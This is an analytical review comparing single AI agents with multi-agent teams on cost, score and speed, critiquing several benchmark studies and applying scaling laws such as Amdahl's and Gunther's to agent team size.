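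| Model and effort | Score, agent / team (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Cost per application, agent / team | Median minutes, agent / team | Extra cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6 / 84.9 | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 | $0.25 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0 / 90.4 | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 | $2.66 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5 / 91.2 | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 | No gain |
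| Opus, maximum | 89.8 / 93.2 | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 | $28.89 |

The last column is the extra cost divided by the extra score. For Sol at medium effort, for example, it is (3.07 − 1.22)/7.3. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and each extra point cost over 100 times as much with Opus's maximum-effort team as with Sol's medium-effort team.

Only the 7.3-point gain is statistically significant. If the team were no better, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 200 such comparisons, which is still convincing after allowing for the four comparisons Vals AI made. The other intervals include zero, so those teams may have gained nothing. Each interval draws on 50 separate applications, so it already reflects much of the luck in individual runs. But Vals AI gives no intervals for cost or time, which may vary just as much.

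The teams' extra cost came mostly from cached input. With Opus at maximum effort, the single agent read a median of 55 million cached tokens per application. In the team, the lead agent read 17 million and the subagents 224 million, because each subagent sent its own copy of the specification and its own growing record to the model with every call. The extra 186 million tokens would cost about $56 even at the Sonnet price for cached input.

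The two models also organised their teams differently. Sol's lead assigned the parts within minutes, let the subagents build them at the same time, and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually began by writing a contract for how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. This more careful method should prevent clashes between parts, but at maximum effort it took 2.3 times as long as a single agent. One of these teams ran out of time while still checking its work.

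### More effort instead of more agents

A user who wants a better result from Sol can also raise the single agent's effort. Going from medium to maximum added 11.4 points for $3.60, or about 32 cents per point. The team at medium effort added only 7.3 points, but it cost slightly less per point and finished in less than a third of the time the maximum-effort agent took.

These two options cost different amounts, so comparing them doesn't show which is better for the same money. A user could match the medium-effort team's average cost of 3.07 dollars by running a single agent at maximum effort on about half of the applications and at medium effort on the rest. The expected score would be 83.5 per cent, compared with the team's 84.9, and the 1.4-point difference is well within the uncertainty of the results. The team's clearer advantage is speed, since a single agent takes about 38 minutes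 on each application it runs at maximum effort.

For Opus, neither option made a significant difference. The single agent at maximum effort scored 1.7 points lower than at medium effort and cost almost six times as much.

Changing the model did more than either. Opus at medium effort scored 91.5 per cent as a single agent for $4.08, while Sol's maximum-effort team scored 90.4 per cent for $8.54. The scores are too close to say which is better, but the single Opus agent cost less than half as much and finished sooner. A company that compared Sol's team only with Sol's single agent would have missed the best option.

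### When a team breaks even

A team pays when the value of what it adds is greater than what it costs. Let ΔS be the points of score it gains, Δt the minutes it saves and ΔC its extra cost. If a point is worth v dollars and a minute is worth h dollars, the team pays when

v × ΔS + h × Δt > ΔC.

If the team is slower, Δt is negative and counts against it.

Sol's maximum-effort team saves 10.8 minutes for $3.72. Ignoring the score, that is worthwhile if a minute is worth more than 34 cents, or about $21 an hour. Many programmers earn more than that, so the team is worth the money if a programmer has nothing else to do while waiting. If the programmer works on something else meanwhile, or the agents run overnight, the time saved may be worth nothing. The team would then be worth the money only for its 1.4-point gain in score, which may not be real.

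Opus's medium-effort team costs more, takes longer and scores slightly lower, so on these figures no values of v and h make it worthwhile. For Opus's maximum-effort team to be worthwhile, a point would have to be worth at least $29, even if the extra 99 minutes cost nothing.

The value of a point often comes from the work of repairing what the agents got wrong. Suppose each point short of 100 takes an engineer 6 minutes to fix, at 60 dollars an hour, so that v is 6 dollars. The total cost per application is then the cost of the agents plus 6 dollars for each missing point:

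| Setup | Agents | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium, single agent | $1 | $134 | $136 |
| Sol, medium, team | $3 | $91 | $94 |
| Sol, maximum, single agent | $5 | $66 | $71 |
| Sol, maximum, team | $9 | $58 | $66 |
| Opus, medium, single agent | $4 | $51 | $55 |
| Opus, medium, team | $9 | $53 | $62 |
| Opus, maximum, single agent | $24 | $61 | $85 |
| Opus, maximum, team | $122 | $41 | $163 |

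Both of Sol's teams beat the corresponding single agents, but the single Opus agent at medium effort is cheaper than either team. The break-even rule must therefore compare a team with the best alternative, which may be a different model. Opus's maximum-effort team would be the cheapest choice only if each point cost more than about $69 to repair. Some errors are that expensive, such as a fault in a payment system that customers notice first.

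Uncertainty in the scores can reverse these conclusions. For someone who values a point at 50 cents and doesn't mind waiting, Sol's medium-effort team adds 3.65 dollars of value for 1.85 dollars. But if the true gain is 2.3 points, the low end of its interval, the team adds only 1.15 dollars of value, less than it costs. The break-even value of a point is 25 cents at the measured gain and ranges from 15 to 80 cents across the interval. So a statistically significant gain can still leave it unclear whether the team is worth its cost. The choice is clear for people who value a point outside that range, such as at 1 dollar, where the team is worth using, or at 10 cents, where it isn't.

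A result that isn't significant also doesn't prove that a team is a waste of money. The interval for Opus's maximum-effort team runs from a worse result to a gain of 8.3 points, and at that gain each point would cost about $12 instead of $29. If a point is worth $50 and time doesn't matter, the team adds an average of $170 of value per application for $98, but it could also produce a net loss of about $170 per application. Many buyers would want more evidence before choosing the team. Repeating the maximum-effort Opus comparison on the 50 applications would cost about $7,300, while repeating Sol's medium-effort comparison would cost about $215.

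## Single agents and teams compared on equal budgets

Vals AI's teams could spend more than its single agents, so some of their gains may have come from the extra spending. To find out whether dividing the work helps by itself, researchers give one agent and a team the same budget. Kim and colleagues did this in a study that first appeared in December 2025 and has since grown from 180 configurations to 260.

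### How the study worked

A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The five arrangements were a single agent, independent agents, an orchestrator with subagents, peers, and a mixture of the last two. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all more than a year old by December 2026. Each team had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement included one. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools and used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task.

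The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change for the worst and best teams. For example, +80.8 per cent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent solves | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Independent, +57% | Orchestrator, +80.8% |
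| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts spread over several websites | 31.8% | Independent, −35% | Peers, +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with email, calendars and customer records | 62.9% | Independent, −11% | Peers, +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | System administration and similar jobs on a command line | 34.4% | Orchestrator, −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | Independent, −14.9% | Mixed, −2.1% |
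| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Independent, −70.0% | Mixed, −39.1% |

Averaged over all results, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Hardly any benchmark had a result close to that average, so it doesn't help predict how a team will do on a particular task.

### A company's filings and a stone wall

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes with records of individual runs. On a financial question, the single agent searched the news about a merger, then searched the company's regulatory filings in little depth, and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another. In the orchestrated team, one agent covered regulators and news, another read the filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The three agents' tasks were separate lines of research, much like the five regional reports.

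In the PlanCraft example, a single agent crafts a diorite wall in three turns. It looks up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in two rows of three), moves the blocks to the crafting grid, and crafts the wall. The team split this work into three roles, only one of which was necessary. One agent researched the recipe, although a lookup is instant, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

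The gain on financial questions may also come partly from the settings. A single agent could take at most ten steps per task, while three subagents could take three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 in all. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum number of steps, which is hard to reconcile with those limits. When every extra step can bring in another document, a team with more steps has an advantage unrelated to how it divides the work.

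### Why a chain of steps suffers from being split

In Minecraft, each crafting action changes the inventory that later actions draw on, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. The work is therefore sequential, and under Ju's classification, sequential work needs only an ordered handoff to be done correctly.

Splitting a chain of steps among agents saves no time, because each new agent has to catch up before it can act. Each message may also leave out something the next agent needs. If each handoff has a 5 per cent chance of losing a necessary detail, a chain of ten handoffs keeps every necessary detail only about 60 per cent of the time. A single agent has all its earlier steps in its own record. On a fixed budget, a team's messages also take up tokens that a single agent would use for planning.

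The PlanCraft results probably overstate how much a well-run handoff hurts performance, though, because none of the four teams was a simple chain. The independent agents were an especially weak design for this task, because a program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, and three crafting plans strung together are unlikely to work as one. The 70 per cent drop is therefore poor evidence about independent attempts in general, which usually end in a vote or a choice between them.

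### The 45 per cent rule

The study's best-known advice is that a team usually isn't worth using once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of a task. The Decoder called it the key rule of thumb. It comes from a regression, an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. In that equation, the effect of having more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect turns negative when P passes 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45 per cent.

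The 0.040 coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which puts the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. If a standard deviation is 20 points, that range is about 19 points wide, even if the other coefficient is exactly right.

The equation also has a more basic problem. It includes the number of agents and five measures of coordination: overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification. Kim and colleagues gave each measure one value per arrangement and used that value on every benchmark, so the six variables take only five sets of values. That is too few for any regression to separate their effects, including the 0.040 for the number of agents.

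Kim and colleagues nevertheless call this saturation effect their most robust finding, because the coefficient on the single agent's success rate stays significant after strict corrections (p = 0.004). But that coefficient is positive, and it shows only that teams also do better on tasks that single agents find easy. The −0.236 coefficient tests whether extra agents help less as the single agent improves. It loses significance both when they correct for testing many terms at once (p = 0.084) and when they allow for similarity among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

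The results for individual models support the rule better than the regression does. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a single agent solved more than 45 per cent of the tasks in eight cases. It beat the best of the four teams in six of them, tied in one and lost in one. In all nine cases where it solved less than 45 per cent, the best team beat it. Those nine wins are weak evidence, since each score comes from only 20 tasks and the best of four noisy scores will usually beat one noisy score. The single agent's six wins are stronger evidence because it won despite that disadvantage.

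Even so, 45 per cent is not a reliable boundary. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored well below it, and an orchestrated team still did 19 per cent worse. On Workbench, single agents scored well above it, and peer agents did slightly better. Vals AI's medium-effort Sol team also beat a single agent that was already far above 45 per cent, but the team could spend more.

### Errors, tools and the choice of arrangement

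Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for agents with an orchestrator. The regression does not clearly support error amplification as an explanation for why some teams fail. Amplification was not a significant predictor (p = 0.66), and neither was its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Its combination with the single agent's success rate was significant at first (p = 0.022), but not after correcting for the number of terms tested.

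A second rule, that tasks with many tools suffer most from teamwork, has weaker support than the study's text suggests. It relies on a negative coefficient for the interaction between efficiency and the number of tools. Since single agents are the most efficient, a negative coefficient would mean that their advantage shrinks as tools multiply, which favours teams if anything. The interaction between overhead and tools points the other way but isn't significant, and the efficiency interaction also loses significance when the results are grouped by benchmark (p = 0.205). The results on Workbench, the benchmark with the most tools (16), fit neither reading well. Peers did 5.6 per cent better than a single agent, and an orchestrated team did 1.2 per cent worse.

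The coordination measures together add little predictive power. An equation with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents has four parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.360, so it explains 36 per cent of the variation in results not used to fit it. The full equation has 20 parameters and reaches 0.373. The gain of 0.013 is much smaller than the spread of 0.170 between rounds of testing. The full equation also has the worst AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters, of the four versions listed (−236.3, where lower is better), although Kim and colleagues say it has the best.

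Their strongest practical claim is that the equation picks the best arrangement for 87 per cent of configurations that weren't used to fit it, compared with 54 per cent for an equation that uses only the model's capability and 20 per cent for random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the equation had already been fitted to other models' results on each kind of task. Someone who had noticed only that every team lost on PlanCraft would also choose correctly there. The 87 per cent therefore applies to a company that has already tested several models and arrangements on its own work and wants to know how another model will do.

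For anything further afield, the study contains a small test that went badly. Kim and colleagues applied the equation to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | Single agent | Mixed team, predicted | Mixed team, actual | Best team, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 56% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 56% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 56% | 40% | 48% |

The equation ranked the mixed team first for all three models, but the mixed team was not the best option for any of them. With GPT-5.2, it did worse than a single agent. The equation made the same predictions for all three models because they have the same general capability score, although their single-agent results differ by up to 11 points.

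### What an equal budget leaves out

Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams equal numbers of reasoning tokens, which puts teams at a disadvantage. Three agents that share 4,800 tokens have about 1,600 each, and less if an orchestrator takes some. Teams also took more turns than a single agent. Independent agents took 58 per cent more, peers 263 per cent, an orchestrated team 285 per cent and the mixed team 515 per cent. A single agent had roughly 670 reasoning tokens per turn, and the mixed team had about 110. With so few tokens per turn, a team may do badly even if its division of labour is good.

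The agents did not all read the same amount of text. If the study's successes-per-token figures are per million tokens, a single agent used about 6,900 tokens per task in total, an orchestrated team 21,500 and the mixed team 33,200. These teams were therefore short of reasoning even though they used 3 to 5 times as many tokens in total.

An equal budget is the right test for someone deciding how to use a fixed budget. But people often turn to a team because a single agent has stopped improving with more tokens, as Opus did when it scored no better at maximum effort than at medium. Comparisons on equal budgets also leave out any time a team saves.

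Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends measuring what a single agent achieves over a range of budgets before crediting a team with any gain, and giving both sides the same checker if either has one. In the pooled studies, teams scored 1.2 points lower on average than a single agent with an equal allowance of thinking tokens or steps, or 2.4 points lower if every study counts equally. Teams were 5.1 points behind when compared with a vote over several single-agent answers. In both cases, the results differed widely between tasks.

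Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested whether the content of agents' messages matters by replacing real messages with placebo messages on an unrelated topic. On a hidden-profile task, where agents should need one another's facts, the real messages did no better than the placebos. The placebos used more tokens, which may have helped, but the result suggests that some of the apparent benefit of collaboration comes from extra computation.

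### Six team designs on short tasks

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared a single agent with six published team designs, all running GPT-4.1. They ran each design three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reading, short programs and instruction-following. All runs had the same step limits, but the designs made different numbers of calls, so the budgets were only loosely equal. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks and token use relative to the single agent, weighted by the number of tasks in each benchmark.

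| Design | How it works | Accuracy | Tokens (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | | 76.7% | 1 |
| EvoAgent | Generates new agents by repeated variation and selection | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | A panel with different roles discusses the answer | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | Agents answer, read one another's answers and revise | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | A planner hands out subtasks | 69.3% | 0.36 |
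| CAMEL | Two agents play roles and instruct each other | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | Agents solve the task in conversation | 67.9% | 0.49 |

In the October results, five of the six designs did worse than the single agent, by 1.7 to 8.8 points. The June version of *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) reported gaps of 2.56 to 11.29 points and found EvoAgent too close to the single agent to tell them apart. That version weighted every benchmark equally, so 30 math competition problems counted as much as 400 reading questions. Weighting the October results the same way would put ChatEval about 5 points behind the single agent instead of 1.7, because ChatEval solved only one or two of those 30 problems in each run.

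Three of the losing designs used half or less of the single agent's tokens, so they might have done better with more. Too few tokens can't explain ChatEval's loss. It did gain 22 points on IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit. A panel can easily check this, but ChatEval's used almost 14 times as many tokens as the single agent to do it. About two-thirds of the extra tasks EvoAgent solved were in one set of 400 reasoning puzzles, and without that set its lead would shrink from 3 points to just over 1.

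Most of these tasks are short and can't be divided among agents, which limits what the comparison can show about teams in general. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual benchmarks for concentrating on isolated reasoning, which doesn't test whether teams protect an agent's context or work in parallel. It still finds that automatically generated teams consistently do worse than single agents and cost more, so EvoAgent's result looks like an exception.

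Fu and colleagues also ran the comparison on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web and using files. Claude Code, also running GPT-4.1 and creating agents as it worked, answered 66.7 per cent correctly, compared with 46.7 per cent for the best fixed team and 37.6 per cent for the single agent. It used about 53,000 tokens per question, while the single agent used 460,000.

This is weaker evidence for letting an agent decide when to create a team than it first appears, because the result comes from one run and Claude Code is a different program, with its own way of running tasks and its own limits. Fu and colleagues don't attribute the gain to any particular feature. Since the workflow needs only a ninth of the tokens, it probably benefits a good deal from how the program manages context. Oddly, it did better on the hardest questions (69 per cent) than on the easiest (60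 per cent), where Jarvis beat it.

### Depth and width

*On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, describes tasks by their depth, meaning the length of the reasoning they require, and their width, meaning the variety of abilities they require. In both theory and experiments, a team's advantage over a single agent grew with depth and, to a lesser extent, with width.

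This seems to contradict PlanCraft, where teams handled chains of dependent steps badly. The difference is that the theory concerns debate, in which every agent works on the whole problem and checks the others' work for mistakes, so no agent has to hand over a half-finished chain.

Long chains of steps also leave more errors for a debate to correct. Suppose a single agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and a debate raises this to 98 per cent. On a task with 5 steps, the chance of getting every step right rises from 77 to 90 per cent. With 20 steps it rises from 36 to 67 per cent, a much larger gain from the same improvement per step. But a debate uses several times as many tokens as one attempt, and a single agent that used those tokens to check its own steps might gain as much.

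Depth is therefore a reason to keep a task's steps with one agent and have someone check them. Width fits the usual argument for specialists more closely, but when the agents are copies of one model, it favours a team only if different instructions or tools make each agent better at its part.

### How failing teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard classification of these failures, which Kim and colleagues summarise as 14 kinds in three groups. Specification failures come from the team's setup or the task description. Misalignment failures occur when agents work at cross purposes or fail to pass on what others need. Verification failures occur when nobody checks the result properly. Judges who sorted failures into the 14 kinds agreed closely (kappa = 0.88).

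Kimi Code's main agent didn't pass on the requirement, which is a specification failure. The mismatched bird and background in Flappy Bird are a misalignment between agents, and the hasty approval by Anthropic's checkers is a verification failure. According to *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026), such analyses show that teams often fail because of their design, not just because the underlying model is too weak. If so, a better model alone won't fix these failures.

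Kim and colleagues used the taxonomy as a starting point to count errors in their own runs. These are the percentages for each type:

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Numerical errors that build up | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Leaving out something established earlier | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
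| Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents | None | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Checks by an orchestrator or by peers reduced the first three kinds of error. The mixed team had the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4 per cent, and made more numerical errors than a single agent, as rounding mistakes passed from one agent to the next. Yet the orchestrated teams' overall success rate was 46.3 per cent, almost the same as the single agents' 46.6. Other losses offset what they gained by avoiding these errors, perhaps because their agents had fewer tokens to think with.

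The records that Fu and colleagues examined also include ChatEval runs in which one panel member had the right answer but the final answer was wrong, because the program lost the right one when it combined the members' contributions or extracted the result. This failure is worth checking for in any team that merges answers, since it may be much easier to fix than the agents' reasoning.

### Folding subagents into the main agent

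In *Building agents* (October 2026), Anthropic advises companies to merge many of their subagents back into one agent, particularly routers (which direct requests to whoever should handle them), planners, and subagents for one area of the business. Companies often give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart.

Anthropic describes a design it often sees, with a classifier to guess what the customer wants, a fixed series of reasoning steps, separate branches for different types of customer, and an orchestrator. It usually advises that one clear set of instructions, four or five simple tools for fetching data, and firm limits on the output would cover most needs. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service, and found that they slowed replies and made the tone inconsistent.

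Cornelißen lists the problems that the advice describes in large organisations. Every handoff is a summary, so it loses detail. Departments build overlapping subagents with no common standards, or add their own rules to shared instructions until the rules contradict each other. Each department tests only its own part, so nobody measures the result the customer gets.

In the folded design, a subagent's instructions become a skill, a file that the main agent loads when it needs it. The main agent already has the whole conversation, so no information is lost in a handoff. AI寒武纪, in *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*, gives the example of a shop customer who wants to return something and may need an agent that can see the order history, the current basket and the catalogue. Separate subagents for each would either fetch the same data repeatedly or pass the customer back and forth. The article also reports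 Anthropic's rule that instructions used in more than a third of conversations go in the permanent instructions, and the rest become skills.

The same guidance reserves subagents in a shop for two cases. One is a self-contained job, such as in-depth research, that requires a lot of reading and returns a short answer. The other is an established system with strict compliance rules, which should take over the conversation completely.

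Apart from Anthropic's comparisons among unnamed customers, the evidence for folding is indirect. According to AI寒武纪, shoppers at stores that adopted Anthropic's design for commerce were 60 per cent more likely to complete a purchase. That figure reflects a package of changes, including faster pages and a memory for customers' preferences, and doesn't show how subagents would have done with the rest of the package. Studies by Kim and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues both found that dividing a task into roles often gains little, but neither tested skills that an agent loads on demand.

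They also tested agents without customers. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers have derived rules for teams of agents in settings with no user, and argues that when there is a user, the burden of proof is on those who favor a team. That argument applies to the shop, since each reply in a conversation depends on what came before.

The evidence against folding a team into one agent comes from work that divides into separate searches. Teams won on the financial questions and in Anthropic's own test of its research system, although the team in that test used more tokens. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's search for security flaws, agents with a forum produced a much longer list than independent agents, but it included only 12 of the 21 flaws the independent agents found. A company that cares about security would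 therefore want both searches.

Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work in fresh contexts, so its exceptions cover these cases. The advice and the results that seem to contradict it therefore mostly concern different tasks. The exception for an agent that struggles with its tools is harder to judge, because Kim and colleagues' results on Workbench suggest that how the team communicates matters at least as much as the number of tools.

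For a company that already has subagents, comparing them directly with the alternatives gives better evidence than any of this. Anthropic offers a kit that identifies which parts of a system might be merged, then tests the alternatives on a mock system or a real one. The company should score whole conversations, because every department's subagent can pass its own tests even when customers have to explain their problem three times.

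## What happens as more agents are added

Kim and colleagues tested teams with three working agents, and Vals AI's lead agents could run up to five subagents at once. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report that a much larger group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, produced OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI never tried a single agent on the problem, so the result doesn't show how much the size of the group mattered.

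Adding agents lets a team do more work at once, but the team also has more work to keep consistent. If the effort this takes grows fast enough, adding agents beyond a certain team size slows the whole team down.

### Why cost can grow faster than the team

If any agent in a team of n may need to talk to any other, the team has n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Five agents have 10 links, ten have 45, and 45 have 990. Agents may leave many of these links unused, so the formula gives an upper limit. If one of the 45 agents is an orchestrator, the team needs only 44 links, but all of them lead to that agent.

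Token use can grow just as steeply. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight agents take turns discussing a question for three rounds, with each agent reading the whole conversation before contributing. Two agents make 6 contributions and read earlier ones 15 times in total. Eight agents make 24 contributions and read earlier ones 276 times. Eight agents write four times as much as two and read about 18 times as much.

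Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described the same problem among programmers in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Training newcomers takes time from the people already working, and each newcomer adds links to maintain.

Brooks also distinguished work by how well it divides. Twice as many people can pick a field of cotton in about half the time, because they hardly need to talk. Other work doesn't divide at all, and his example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. People can divide software work, but the parts depend on one another, so some of the time saved goes into communication.

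The computer architect Gene Amdahl had worked out the limit for computers in 1967. Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes for a job, and 5 of those minutes go on work that nobody can share, such as planning it. With N agents the job takes

95/N + 5 minutes.

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes, and 5 of those minutes are work that can't be shared. Even a thousand agents need more than 5 minutes, so no team can be more than 20 times as fast as one agent. If half the job can't be shared, the limit is twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, each extra agent helps less than the last. An extra agent never slows the team down, because the law leaves out the time agents spend communicating.

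### Gunther's universal scalability law

The performance analyst Neil Gunther added a term for communication. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, write the throughput of N processors, relative to one, as

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1)).

The coefficient a measures contention, the delay when processors have to take turns. The coefficient b measures the delay from keeping their separate copies of data consistent, and this delay grows with the number of pairs of processors. If b is 0, the equation becomes Amdahl's law, and a is the share of the work that can't be divided. If both are 0, throughput grows in proportion to N, as in a parallel search of read-only text. Tasks that change shared data, such as taking online reservations, have both kinds of delay.

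The equation is easier to read as the time for a fixed job. If one agent needs 100 minutes, N agents need 100/C(N), which is

100 × [(1 − a)/N + a + b(N − 1)].

The three terms are the shared work, the work nobody can share, and the time spent keeping everyone consistent. With the illustrative values a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, the result is:

| Agents | Shared work (min) | Unshared work (min) | Keeping consistent (min) | Total time (min) | Speed relative to one agent | Agent-minutes |
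|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 5 | 0 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 5 | 1 | 53.5 | 1.9 | 107 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 5 | 4 | 28.0 | 3.6 | 140 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 9 | 23.5 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 5 | 19 | 28.8 | 3.5 | 575 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 5 | 39 | 46.4 | 2.2 | 1,855 |

The team is fastest when N is the square root of (1 − a)/b, here 9.7, or about ten agents. Twenty agents are slower than ten and no faster than five. The fastest team is also poor value, since going from five agents to ten saves 4.5 minutes and uses 95 more agent-minutes. (Becker and Murphy's best team size rests on a similar balance, but they maximise output per worker.)

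Removing the unshared work would raise the peak from 4.3 to 5.3 times one agent's speed but leave the best team size at about ten. Cutting b to a quarter of its value would double the best size to about 20 and raise the peak to 6.9. Making a larger team worthwhile therefore requires reducing what the agents need to tell one another, for example by dividing the work differently.

Holtman and Gunther fitted the equation to measurements of WebSphere, IBM's software for running web applications. The fit gave a = 0.18 and b = 0.0005, which puts the peak at about 42 simultaneous users. They add that the equation's proof also relates it to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors.

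### Whether agent teams follow the curve

None of the studies below fitted Gunther's equation to a team of agents, but several tested parts of it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law most directly, giving teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks. In the most parallel sets, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed sets, ten formed a chain, and in the most serial sets, 16 depended on one another. Amdahl's law limits five agents to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times the speed of one agent on these sets, respectively.

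The teams' speeds followed that order. On the most parallel sets, they fell well short of the limit with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but the shortfall with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not significant. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as one agent. When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median team was slower than one agent, at 0.88 times its speed. These agents overwrote one another's files and started subtasks before their prerequisites. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned subtasks. Their token use rose with team size, but their speed did not.

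Self-organising teams had one advantage in that a fast agent could take over work a slow one hadn't started. Five agents are too few to show where performance peaks, and Mieczkowski and colleagues leave Gunther's law to future work.

Li and colleagues did find a peak, but in accuracy rather than speed. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on abstract algebra was 61 per cent for two agents, 73 per cent for four and 65 per cent for eight. Li and colleagues had padded every conversation to the same length, so having more text to read can't alone explain the decline. However, each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the scores were 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. The researchers claim this rise and fall only for systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat a single agent. Smaller models didn't meet that condition and mostly did worse with more agents.

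*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four designs, with one to seven agents, on command-line tasks. Performance peaked at an intermediate design. Cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, perhaps because they passed on summaries instead of whole conversations. The designs also differed in structure, so the number of agents may not explain the peak.

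A team can also stop improving because its members repeat one another. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes its name from an engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them pull together. It proposes a law with two parameters, estimated from a small trial, for how many of N agents contribute independent evidence. In one case the number has a hard ceiling. A standard formula from statistics shows how a ceiling can arise. If the agents' errors have a correlation of r, their N answers are worth

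N / (1 + r(N − 1))

independent ones. This is Amdahl's law with r in place of a. With r = 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones, and no number is worth more than five. Better communication can't raise that ceiling, though using different models might.

### Larger teams with a hierarchy

Zarov and colleagues trained a language model to work as a small company, in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. Coordination took 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight. If each link between two agents took 12 per cent of each agent's time, as it did for the pair, nine agents who all talked to one another would spend 96 per cent of their time coordinating, while nine who reported through a hierarchy would spend 21 per cent. The measured 30 per cent is much closer to the figure for the hierarchy.

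Runs with very little or a great deal of coordination scored below average. The best share of working time to spend on coordination was 5 to 15 per cent for small teams and 15 to 20 per cent for large ones. The largest teams typically spent more than that.

Eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as many lines of code as one. The chief executive can also write code, so this compares nine agents with two, and proportional output would have been 4.5 times as much. Eight specialists wrote 3.9 times as much as one on open-ended tasks, but only 1.9 times as much on tasks with a fixed specification, where extra agents may run out of useful things to write. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and the curve Zarov and colleagues fitted can only rise, so it couldn't have shown a peak.

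Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test in which teams of one to a hundred agents worked on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, but the gains shrank. If those scores behave like throughput, the peak is at a hundred agents or more, and b is at most about 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the table. On one of the tasks, writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, the hundred agents organised themselves into two levels, with about a dozen acting as deputies to the lead.

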